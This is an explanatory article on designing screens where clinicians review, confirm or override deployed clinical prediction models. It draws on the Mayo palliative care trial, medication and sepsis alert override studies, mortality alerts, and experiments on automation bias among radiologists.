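# Designing Interfaces for Expert Review and Correction of Deployed Clinical Prediction Models

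## What reviewing and correcting a clinical prediction involves

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease, to deteriorate or die within a stated period (the prediction horizon), or to need a particular service. Some models are short sums of points that a nurse could work out on paper. Others are machine-learning models, which a computer fits to the records of many thousands of past patients. A model is deployed once a hospital or practice routinely runs it on current patients and shows the results to staff. Often a clinician judges the result before anyone acts on it, and can set it aside. The value of that judgement depends a good deal on the screen where the clinician makes it and on what the hospital does with the answer.

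A palliative care screening programme at Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, shows the whole process on a manageable scale. Palliative care treats the symptoms and distress of people with serious illness and helps them decide what they want from treatment. Doctors often refer patients late, although palliative care is not only for the dying. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* (Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan to search the clinic's primary care population of about 119,000 adults every week for people a palliative care specialist should consider.

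### From patient record to stored answer

The model's inputs come from the ordinary medical record: age, sex, laboratory values, diagnosis codes, opioid use, pain scores, earlier hospital stays, and the time since the last appointment. Heinzen and colleagues built it on data from 116,108 past patients, who had 571 palliative care consultations among them. It therefore estimates the chance of a consultation, not the need for one. Patients who needed palliative care but were never referred appear in the training data as patients without a consultation. The protocol acknowledges that past consultations may be skewed towards some groups of patients and scarce in others.

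Each weekly run gives every eligible patient a score. In testing on past data, the scores ranked patients very well, with a concordance of 0.96 (the trial's later results give 0.94). Concordance is roughly the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the earlier consultation has the higher score. Mayo listed the 40 highest-scoring patients each week instead of setting a fixed threshold, the score above which a prediction leads to action. The fortieth patient's score therefore served as that week's threshold and could change from week to week. Forty patients are about one in 3,000 of those the model scored.

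Two palliative care specialists saw the 40 names on a purpose-built screen, next to relevant clinical information, and opened the full record when they needed more. They could accept a patient, meaning that a referral looked appropriate, or "snooze" the patient, which rejected the name for 90 days. A shorter snooze lasted two weeks in the trial plan and seven days in the actual trial. When specialists accepted a patient, they messaged the primary care doctor to recommend a consultation. The doctor decided whether to order it, and the patient decided whether to go. A database behind the screen stored the study's data, and statisticians later used the specialists' answers to calculate how often they had accepted a patient.

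Mayo has a second palliative care model, Control Tower, which is easily mistaken for this one but is for patients already in hospital. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* (Wilson, Philpot and colleagues, 2021) describes its scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are coloured red from 7 upwards. On weekdays, an operator picks the 12 patients in greatest need, a number chosen to match what the palliative care team could handle, and emails the team about them. The primary care programme was adapted from the hospital one, and the two systems share several developers and a statistical method.

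Control Tower also shows how a score can go wrong before any clinician sees it. Faust, Wilson and colleagues report in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* that the model uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. The monitoring team noticed a gradual fall in tests for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The clinical practice had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that was absent from the training data, so the model was missing results that were in the record. If a clinician rejected a patient because the score was distorted in this way, the decision would be correct for that patient, but the fault would remain for all the others.

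### What the trial found

The primary care trial ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Mayo brought its 42 care teams into the programme in random order, a new group every 42 days, so teams served first as controls and later as the treated group (a stepped-wedge design). The model scored 118,049 patients and put 934 of them on the list, some up to seven times, for 1,592 listings in all. The specialists accepted 230 patients at least once. They sent messages about 142, the primary care doctors ordered consultations for 72, and 37 patients had completed one by the end of the pilot.

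The main measure was the number of days until 0.1% of the population had received a consultation, which was 60.9 with the programme and 71.8 under usual care. The estimated probability that the programme shortened this time was 0.88, and the ranges around the two figures overlap widely (47.8 to 79.4 days against 50.9 to 103.8). The time until consultations were ordered was 42.8 days with the programme and 63.9 under usual care, with a probability above 0.99 that the programme shortened it. Heinzen and colleagues had planned the trial to detect at least a doubling of the consultation rate, but the gain in completed consultations was closer to a fifth. The programme very probably led doctors to order consultations sooner, but it is still uncertain whether patients were seen sooner.

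The trial has another limitation for designers of review screens. It compared the combination of model, specialist and message with usual care. No group of doctors received the model's list directly, and no specialists searched for patients without a model, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the specialists' judgement from that of the model. The two specialists were also investigators in the trial and knew which arm each patient was in.

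### What a correction changes

A reviewer confirms a prediction by accepting it as it stands, adjusts it by changing its value (for example, from a 60% risk to 30%), and overrides it by replacing it or acting against it. A correction is any recorded adjustment or override. On the Mayo screen, a specialist could confirm a prediction by accepting it and override it by snoozing, but could not adjust it to record that a patient belonged lower on the list.

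A correction may change the patient's care, the displayed score, or the data that the hospital later uses to evaluate or retrain the model. It can change one without changing the others, as happened in the Mayo trial. When a specialist accepted a patient in the treatment arm, a message went out. Accepting a patient in the control arm only added an entry to the study's data and had no effect on care. Snoozing a patient took the name off the list without revising the score, and the name came back if the patient still ranked high enough when the snooze period ended.

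The trial's statisticians used the specialists' answers to evaluate the model. Some developers also feed such answers back into their models. In 2026 Mayo Clinic and the company Bayesian Health announced a new tool for finding hospital patients who may benefit from palliative care, which, according to the press release, "continuously learns from clinician feedback". The release does not explain which feedback the tool learns from or how, and Mayo declares a financial interest in the product.

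It matters which clicks count as feedback, because the same click can mean several things. Mayo's specialists used the 90-day snooze for, among others, patients who had recently discussed their goals of care and patients whose symptoms were already under control. In both cases the model may well have been right that the patient had palliative needs, but somebody was already meeting them. The short snooze suited a patient who was in hospital that week, when the specialist's answer was "not now". A patient ranked high because of a faulty entry in the record would presumably get a 90-day snooze too, since the protocol describes no option for marking a prediction wrong and no field for a reason. If Mayo retrained the model on snoozes as though each one meant "no need", the model would come to rank patients lower because their care was going well.

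The same ambiguity arose at the next step, when primary care doctors ordered no consultation for about half of the patients in the messages. Of the 92 doctors who received a survey, 28 answered. Ten of them cited the patient's lack of interest as a reason, 6 cited bad timing, and only 2 disagreed with the recommendation. The sample is small, but counting every missing order as a disagreement would have been wrong for most of these doctors.

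A patient's risk of an outcome is different from the patient's need for care. Palliative care tools most often predict death, but Wilson and colleagues point out that many patients at risk of dying do not need palliative care, and many who would benefit from it are not at risk of dying soon. *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* therefore surveyed primary care doctors at four practices of Brigham and Women's Hospital about their own patients whom a machine-learning tool had flagged for a high risk of death within a year. The survey asked whether these patients needed a conversation about serious illness or other palliative care. A single "disagree" button doesn't show whether the doctor disputes the risk or the need. Control Tower's procedure comes closer to separating the two, because the palliative care team records whether it agreed with the algorithm and the study logs keep the reasons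 for rejection.

### The forms in which predictions arrive

What a clinician can say in reply also depends on how the prediction arrives. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, reviewed published deployments and found five forms:

- An interruptive alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. It was the commonest form of alert.
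- A passive display puts the score on a chart or dashboard, where clinicians look at it when they choose to, or don't.
- A worklist gathers the patients at highest risk, as at Mayo. *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations*, a scoping review, describes another, on which cancer clinicians could see up to six of the coming week's patients with the highest predicted risk of death within six months.
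- A linked order attaches the recommended action to the prediction. Some sepsis alerts, for example, include a link that opens a ready-made set of orders once the clinician ticks a box.
- A team message goes to particular people by pager or electronic in-basket.

Hospitals combine these forms. Mayo gave its specialists a worklist and its primary care doctors a message. The forms differ in what they record about a clinician's response. An interruptive alert always produces a click, but the clinician may have clicked only to close the window. A passive display may produce no record, and then reviewers can't tell whether the clinician looked and agreed or never looked. Default agreement, which counts a prediction as accepted unless a clinician objects, assumes that the clinician agreed. Mayo's screen used active confirmation, so a primary care doctor received a message only after a specialist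 had accepted the patient.

### Thresholds, missed patients and false alarms

How many predictions land in front of a reviewer, and how many of them are worth the time, depends on the threshold and on the base rate, the share of the population that has the condition in question. In Mayo's training data the base rate was about 0.5% over fifteen months (571 consultations among 116,108 patients). Take 10,000 invented patients with the same base rate, so that 50 of them need palliative care, and apply one model at two thresholds:

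| | Flagged | Flagged, in need | Flagged, not in need | In need, missed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 50% |
| Lower threshold | 400 | 40 | 360 | 10 | 80% | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients in need whom the model flags (20 of 50, then 40 of 50). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really are in need (20 of 40, then 40 of 400). Lowering the threshold raises the first and, as a rule, lowers the second. The base rate enters through this relation, in which the false positive rate is the share of patients without the need whom the model flags all the same:

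positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

At the lower threshold the false positive rate is only 3.6% (360 in 9,950), but patients without the need outnumber the others by 199 to 1, so most alarms are false. If the same model were used on a ward where one patient in five needs the service, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, its positive predictive value would rise from 10% to about 85%. Wilson and colleagues worked with a similar proportion when planning the Control Tower trial, a consultation rate of 18.4% among eligible hospital stays. A positive predictive value therefore means little outside the population that produced it.

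The Mayo trial's positive predictive value of 0.18 also needs careful reading, because it is the share of presentations that the specialists accepted (273 of 1,512). It measures the specialists' agreement, so a patient whose needs were already being met counts against the model. The model was built to predict consultations, and 112 of the 934 listed patients (12%) had one within 12 weeks, though the programme's own messages probably raised that number. Nobody can calculate the sensitivity, because the specialists never reviewed patients ranked below fortieth.

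The table also shows the designer's main conflict, which is between review burden (the clinician time and attention that reviewing takes) and the errors that go unseen without review. At the higher threshold, a reviewer reads two records for each patient found. Lowering the threshold finds 20 more patients but adds 360 records to review, or 18 for each additional patient. Clinicians do not sustain that workload indefinitely. Amusa and colleagues cite a warning score at two Duke University hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts, of which the nursing staff ignored 86%.

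A review also doesn't catch every error that it covers. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output against other evidence or instead of looking for it, may lead a reviewer to accept a patient largely because the name is on the list. If the hospital takes corrections late, hindsight bias also affects them, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was.

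Mayo shifted the burden of false alarms from primary care doctors to specialists. Heinzen and colleagues wanted the primary care doctors to hear only about patients whom a specialist had already checked, which left the specialists with more than five records to review for each one they accepted. By the end of the pilot, the investigators thought that the chart reviews might limit the programme's use in its current form, and they proposed giving the reviews to a nurse coordinator, as Mayo had already done in its hospitals.

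## How often clinicians override predictions and how often they are right

Mayo's specialists turned down about 82% of the presentations they reviewed, but they snoozed patients for several reasons, so that figure alone can't show how often the model was wrong. The best-known override rates have the same problem. They come from an older technology, the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug.

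### Medication alerts

A medication alert follows a fixed rule. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders a penicillin, a window opens, and the doctor overrides the alert by going ahead with the order. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found that prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then went through patients' charts and judged the overrides against criteria drawn from guidelines and earlier research. They found anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, with wide differences between kinds of alert:

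| What the alert concerns | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

These limits are approximate, since the review's list of studies includes a kidney result of 12% and no interaction result above 84%. Poly and colleagues could not assess the risk of bias because the studies differed too much. Sixteen of the 23 studies share a co-author, D. W. Bates, so the evidence comes from fewer than 23 research groups.

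An override counts as "appropriate" here if the prescriber's reason, often a stock phrase such as "will monitor", held up on review, whether or not the patient was harmed. In one intensive care study, reviewers counted 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. At least five in six of the inappropriate overrides had no such event, so a reviewer who looked only at patient outcomes would have judged most of them appropriate.

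More recent override rates are also hard to generalise. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts from 2020 to 2024 about common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), but the rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. Nearly all the overrides (845) were for patients who had taken such a painkiller before. Prescribers overrode about 4% of the alerts for patients who had not.

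None of these rates applies to prediction models. A doctor who overrides a medication alert goes ahead with an order she has already chosen, whereas a doctor who overrides a prediction usually leaves the patient's care unchanged. Correctness is also judged differently. A pharmacist can check the next day whether two drugs interact and whether the prescriber had a sound reason to combine them. But if a patient with a predicted 30% risk of death survives, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, because seven in ten such patients should survive. Override rates also depend on the alert threshold, so the same model could have quite different rates in two hospitals that set different thresholds, even if their doctors are equally good.

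### Agreement with mortality alerts

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) analysed how hospitalists (doctors who look after patients during a hospital stay) responded to a deployed deep-learning model. The model flagged patients at high risk of dying. When a patient's score reached 25%, it sent an alert prompting the doctor to hold a goals-of-care discussion, a conversation about what the patient wants from treatment. Doctors could mark whether they agreed with the alert. Between December 2020 and December 2024, they answered 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them. They disagreed more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill, and with certain diagnoses, including COVID-19.

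Saleska and colleagues then compared two ways of shortening the list of high-risk patients. One kept only the patients whose doctors had agreed with the alert. The other ignored the doctors' opinions and raised the threshold from 25% to 50%. The researchers measured both by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both methods scored about 0.55 to 0.57 for death within 30 days.

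These values are low partly because every patient in the comparison had already scored at least 25%. A model can separate very sick patients from the rest of a hospital and still do poorly at ranking the very sick among themselves. The doctors assessed the same restricted group.

The two methods made different errors, however. Filtering by the doctors' agreement gave higher sensitivity, so the list kept more of the patients who later died. It gave lower overall accuracy and lower specificity, the share of surviving patients left off the list. This fits the low rate of disagreement, since doctors who accept 84% of alerts will keep most patients on the list, whether or not those patients later die. Saleska and colleagues conclude that the doctors' judgement did not meaningfully improve prediction, but that finding more of the dying patients may be preferable when the purpose is to start a conversation.

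The 15.7% disagreement rate excludes alerts that doctors did not answer. If doctors had ignored as many alerts as they answered, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 58%, depending on how often they disagreed with the alerts they ignored. The doctors' answers may also have influenced the outcome used to judge them. When they agreed with an alert, they were much more likely to document a goals-of-care discussion, refer the patient to palliative care or change the patient's code status, the instruction on whether staff should attempt resuscitation. Patients who decline resuscitation may die sooner, so some of the doctors' apparent accuracy could be a consequence of their agreement.

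*Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) appears to report an early stage of the same programme, with three of the same authors and the same threshold, and describes more fully how the alerts arrived. Each morning, a member of the study team messaged the doctor through the record's chat function, with multiple-choice replies that encouraged a conversation. Doctors documented goals-of-care discussions for 60% of the 168 patients, against 16% of matched patients at other hospitals. Only 11 of the 168 (7%) died within 30 days of admission, although the group's average score was 0.44. The score also covered deaths later in the hospital stay and discharge to hospice care, so the gap does not directly measure the model's error. Still, a doctor who had answered "this patient will not die within 30 days"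 to every alert would have been right 93% of the time.

A high rate of agreement can be just as hard to interpret. In a pilot study at an Indiana hospital, Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, sent hospitalists alerts about 42 patients transferred from elsewhere. The hospitalists agreed in all 42 cases that the patient was at risk of dying, so the override rate was zero. But they graded the risk as high for only 8 patients, moderate for 17 and mild for 17. They planned a goals-of-care discussion or a palliative care consultation, which the alert was meant to prompt, for only 9. The agreement question covered only whether the patient was at risk, which is difficult to deny for a seriously ill patient in hospital.

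### When an override is worth having

For a yes/no prediction, overriding means flipping the answer. Let q be the share of overrides that are right. Each right override brings some benefit (a false alarm avoided, for example), and each wrong one does some harm (a patient missed). Overriding leaves patients better off on balance only when

q × benefit > (1 − q) × harm

or, rearranged, when q is greater than harm ÷ (benefit + harm). If the two are equal, clinicians need to be right in more than half of their overrides. Suppose instead that a dismissed alert costs a dying patient the last chance to talk about treatment, and that the hospital counts this as three times as bad as an unnecessary conversation is wasteful. Clinicians then need to be right more than 75% of the time. If the hospital counts it as ten times as bad, they need more than 91%.

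Those percentages are less demanding than they look, because a clinician who dismissed alerts at random could also be right most of the time. If 25% of flagged patients die, random dismissals would be "right" 75% of the time because the other patients survive. A 25% death rate is realistic. In the Indiana pilot, 21 of the 84 patients in the alerted and comparison groups died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. Override accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with the base rate in the flagged group.

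In the following invented example, 250 of 1,000 flagged patients die. Clinicians dismiss 160 alerts, about the same share as in the preprint by Saleska and colleagues. The last two columns count each dismissed alert as a gain of one if the patient survives and a loss of three or ten if the patient dies.

| How clinicians choose the 160 | Dismissed, lived | Dismissed, died | Dismissals "right" | AUC of their answers | Net gain, death counts 3 | Net gain, death counts 10 |
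|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 120 | 40 | 75% | 0.50 | 0 | −280 |
| With modest skill | 142 | 18 | 89% | 0.56 | +88 | −38 |
| Worse than chance | 104 | 56 | 65% | 0.46 | −64 | −456 |

Clinicians in the bottom row would do less harm by dismissing patients at random, yet they could truthfully report that about two-thirds of their overrides were right. The middle row has an AUC in the range that Saleska and colleagues found. Its accuracy of 89% and AUC of 0.56 describe the same 160 decisions, though the first sounds excellent and the second almost useless. The clinicians choose their few dismissals fairly well but leave 608 of the 750 survivors on the list as false alarms. These lower the AUC, which for yes-or-no answers is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is more informative to compare the death rate among dismissed patients, 11% in this row, with the rate among confirmed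 patients, 28%. If the two rates are the same, the clinicians' answers add nothing to the score.

The table also shows why a hospital can't judge the value of overrides by accuracy alone. Overrides by the modestly skilled clinicians improve results when a missed death has a weight of three but worsen them when the weight is ten.

A hospital's choice of threshold sometimes implies this ratio. If it chose a 25% threshold because the expected benefit of acting on a patient at that risk equals the expected harm, it has in effect counted one missed patient as equal to three false alarms, and overrides must be right more than 75% of the time. In general, q must exceed one minus the threshold. This rule fails when the hospital chose its threshold for another reason, as Mayo did when it listed 40 patients a week.

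### Sepsis alerts at five hospitals

The largest set of recorded clinician responses cited here comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model that Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals. It flags possible sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and early antibiotics matter. TREWS places an icon in the patient list without interrupting anyone. A doctor or other senior clinician who opens it can see the reasons for the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis at that moment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study based on interviews with 20 clinicians, describes a 285-bed community hospital where TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction.

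Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591. Clinicians recorded an answer for 89% of the flagged visits, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the visits they evaluated and dismissed the alert in the other 62%. That override rate is ordinary for medication alerts and does not necessarily mean that clinicians distrusted the system.

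When researchers later applied a standard definition of sepsis to the records, about 27% of the evaluated patients met it. Clinicians had confirmed the alert for 71% of these patients. By the published counts, about seven in eight of their dismissals were correct under that definition, whereas random dismissals would have been correct about 73% of the time. Their answers had an AUC of about 0.73, well above the 0.55 to 0.57 for mortality. Clinicians may find it easier to judge a patient's present condition, which they can examine at the bedside, than to predict death in the next month.

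Two features of the comparison make it less reliable than it appears. The later definition counted orders that indicate suspected infection, and a clinician who confirms an alert is likely to place such orders, so the clinician's answer can affect whether the patient counts as having sepsis. (A hospital that retrained its model on these answers would have the same problem.) The clinicians also judged whether the patient had sepsis at the time, while the definition covered the whole stay, so some dismissals that later looked wrong may have been correct when they were made.

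Even so, clinicians dismissed 712 alerts (29%) among 2,463 patients with sepsis who received a long course of antibiotics and a prompt evaluation. They were more likely to dismiss alerts when the usual symptoms were absent, when the patient was younger, and in the evening or at night. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had recently used the tool dismissed fewer. Clinicians also dismissed more alerts for patients with more severe acute illness, the reverse of what Saleska and colleagues found for mortality. One plausible explanation is that severe illness makes death seem more likely but also offers other explanations for the signs of sepsis. Dismissals when the usual symptoms are absent are a problem for designers, because an early warning could be most useful for patients who don't look septic.

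After adjustment, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours than for patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed or had not evaluated by then. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, summarise a further analysis of 6,877 patients in which prompt confirmation was associated with a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower. They caution that clinicians' responses were not randomised. Clinicians may confirm the more recognisable cases, or respond faster on better-staffed shifts, and those patients might have done better even without an alert. The team that reported the figures on clinicians' responses and antibiotic timing included developers of TREWS with a financial interest in Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology.

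There is less randomised evidence on sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only 3 of its 11 studies measured care or patient outcomes after deployment. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% under usual care. That result supports giving staff an alert, but it can't show whether staff overrode the right alerts, because the trial only compared groups with and without the alert.

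Clinicians respond to few systems as consistently as they do to TREWS. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The other 87% can't usefully be counted as overrides, because staff gave no response to interpret. Poor predictions probably contributed to the low response rate. In a validation study of 38,455 hospital stays that Azamfirei and colleagues cite, the Epic model detected a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

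### Answers between yes and no

The studies discussed so far recorded one response to each alert, but clinicians often accept part of what a system proposes. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed this by asking 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud during a simulation. Each clinician treated four sepsis patients drawn from real records, the first without computer advice and the other three with it. The model, called the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Because it recommends a treatment rather than predicting a risk, nobody could say for certain which answer was correct. The researchers also picked cases in which the model departed from common practice, so their counts describe ways of responding and aren't estimates of how often clinicians would override the model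 in a hospital.

The clinicians fell into four groups:

- Seven ignored the advice. It changed none of their 21 decisions, although it made some of them doubt their choice.
- Three considered it as a whole and took it or left it. They followed it in 3 of 9 decisions, mainly when they were unsure.
- Two relied on it, accepting at least some part in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated. They made 18 of their 36 decisions without its influence, and in others they took the parts that they found convincing.

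Clinicians negotiated in several ways. Some accepted the fluids and rejected the vasopressor, or the reverse. Some agreed with the treatment but not the dose. The model had learned doses that looked odd at the bedside, and one clinician compared 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Others changed the timing. One had no strong objection to a vasopressor but wanted to start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient's blood pressure had not responded. A system that recorded only whether clinicians agreed would count this as an override, even if she followed the advice two hours later.

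Participants in this study chose exactly the treatment that the model recommended in about 42% of decisions when they had seen the recommendation and 33% when they had not, so most of the matches would probably have occurred anyway. Explanations of the model's reasoning made participants more confident without noticeably changing how often they matched it. However, everyone saw the versions in the same order, so the researchers could not separate the effect of an explanation from that of growing familiarity.

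Partial acceptance is common in live practice too. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial of advice from a large language model, reports on 1,000 red alerts, which appeared when the model classified the documented care as incorrect or harmful. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is 23.2% if partial acceptance counts as following the advice, and 80.5% if it counts as an override.

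An expert panel rated 92% of those outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and judged only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions to be justified. The clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 decisions that the panel called unjustified must have come from clinicians who followed some or all of it. The panel was judging the care as a whole, so the 28.4% figure is not strong evidence against overriding and can't serve as an estimate of q.

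In the intensive care study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said that a bedside assessment would help them decide. They might raise the patient's legs or use ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help, and several regarded such findings as more reliable than any information available to the model. Such evidence could make an override better than the prediction it replaces. However, the participants had only the recorded data and a short description of each patient, so the simulation could not test how often a bedside assessment would have changed their minds or shown that the model was wrong.

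## Automation bias and its opposite in clinical review

A clinician can often learn things at the bedside that a model has no access to, but only if she looks for them. A prediction already on the screen may change what she looks for and how much weight she gives to what she finds. If she relies on it too readily, she accepts the model's errors, and if she distrusts it, she rejects correct predictions along with wrong ones. Designers have to watch for both failures, because a measure that makes clinicians more sceptical of wrong predictions can also make them more sceptical of correct ones.

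### How automation bias arises

Automation bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission, which van Zyl (2026) defines in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In an error of commission, a clinician follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a doctor might treat a patient for sepsis because of an alert when the chart points to heart failure. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt her. For example, a doctor might never consider sepsis because no alert appeared. Reviewers can't correct errors of omission from a worklist of flagged patients, since the patients concerned aren't on it.

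The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In a 2010 review of human-factors research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed the problem largely to attention, since people handling several tasks tend to watch the automated one less closely. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of automation bias included clinical decision support. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) argue in *Black Box Warning* that people also naturally take the path of least mental effort, which often means accepting a machine's output at face value.

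A run of correct outputs makes it more tempting for reviewers to check less. If a model is right 49 times out of 50, a reviewer who checks every case makes 49 checks that change nothing for each error she catches. Checking less is understandable, but it leaves her poorly prepared for the case the model gets wrong.

When a condition is rare, most of a model's correct outputs are for patients it does not flag. At the lower threshold in the earlier hypothetical example, nine in ten alerts were false, but the model was right about 99.9% of the patients it did not flag. A clinician using such a model could learn both to dismiss its alerts and to feel safe when there is no alert. None of the experiments described below tested this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that automation bias and distrust occur in different kinds of people.

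Van Zyl reports that recent reviews found automation bias more often when people had to decide quickly. Users also defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera examined this difficulty, which they called verification complexity, in a 2017 review.

Clinical outputs differ greatly in how easily a doctor can check them. She can compare an allergy warning with the allergy list in seconds. She can't do this with a predicted 30% risk of death within a year, because the record contains nothing to compare it with, so she would have to redo the whole estimate herself. Sánchez suggests that a similar difference may explain why AI has helped radiologists and endoscopists, who can look again at the spot the system marked, more than it has helped physicians with open-ended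 diagnosis. He presents this as an untested hypothesis.

Some of the problem has little to do with whether advice comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaces a model's wrong answer with a senior colleague's wrong answer may therefore gain very little.

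### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known clinical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a BI-RADS category that the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested, but the product did not exist and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

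| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases. The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right.

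The difference between the columns reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from correct ones. Every mammogram carried a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how these radiologists would have performed unaided. All the readers also saw the ten correct cases at the start, so the effect of those cases is unknown. As Sánchez notes, the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The readings also had no clinical consequences. The experiment gives good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level, but very little evidence of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

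Studying errors of omission requires a different experiment, in which the system misses something. Sánchez summarises a 2026 experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while equipment tracked their eyes. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI.

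The eye tracking gives some idea of why. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, states that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them. Some readers hardly looked at the cancer, so not every miss came from seeing it and then deferring to the AI. A disagree button doesn't help with this kind of error, because the reader has nothing to disagree with. But the test had only ten readers, and the AI was wrong in almost half of the cases by design, so the 32-point drop is no better a guide to routine practice than the figures of Dratsch and colleagues.

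A smaller study of brain scans found a larger effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, in 20 cases, once with AI marks and once without. Where the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the unchanged figure for very experienced readers doesn't establish that they are immune.

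### When the system is usually right

A laboratory experiment on knee injuries, published in 2023, used a working AI system and a more realistic error rate. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals in China checked 200 magnetic resonance scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. They read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, in random order and at least 14 days apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

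With the AI, the clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. The researchers attributed 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias, which they defined as a reading that the clinician got right alone and wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. In the opposite direction, 833 readings went from wrong to right after a correct AI diagnosis. The published counts also allow a comparison that the headline figures hide:

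| AI diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.9% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9.1% | 77% | 67% |
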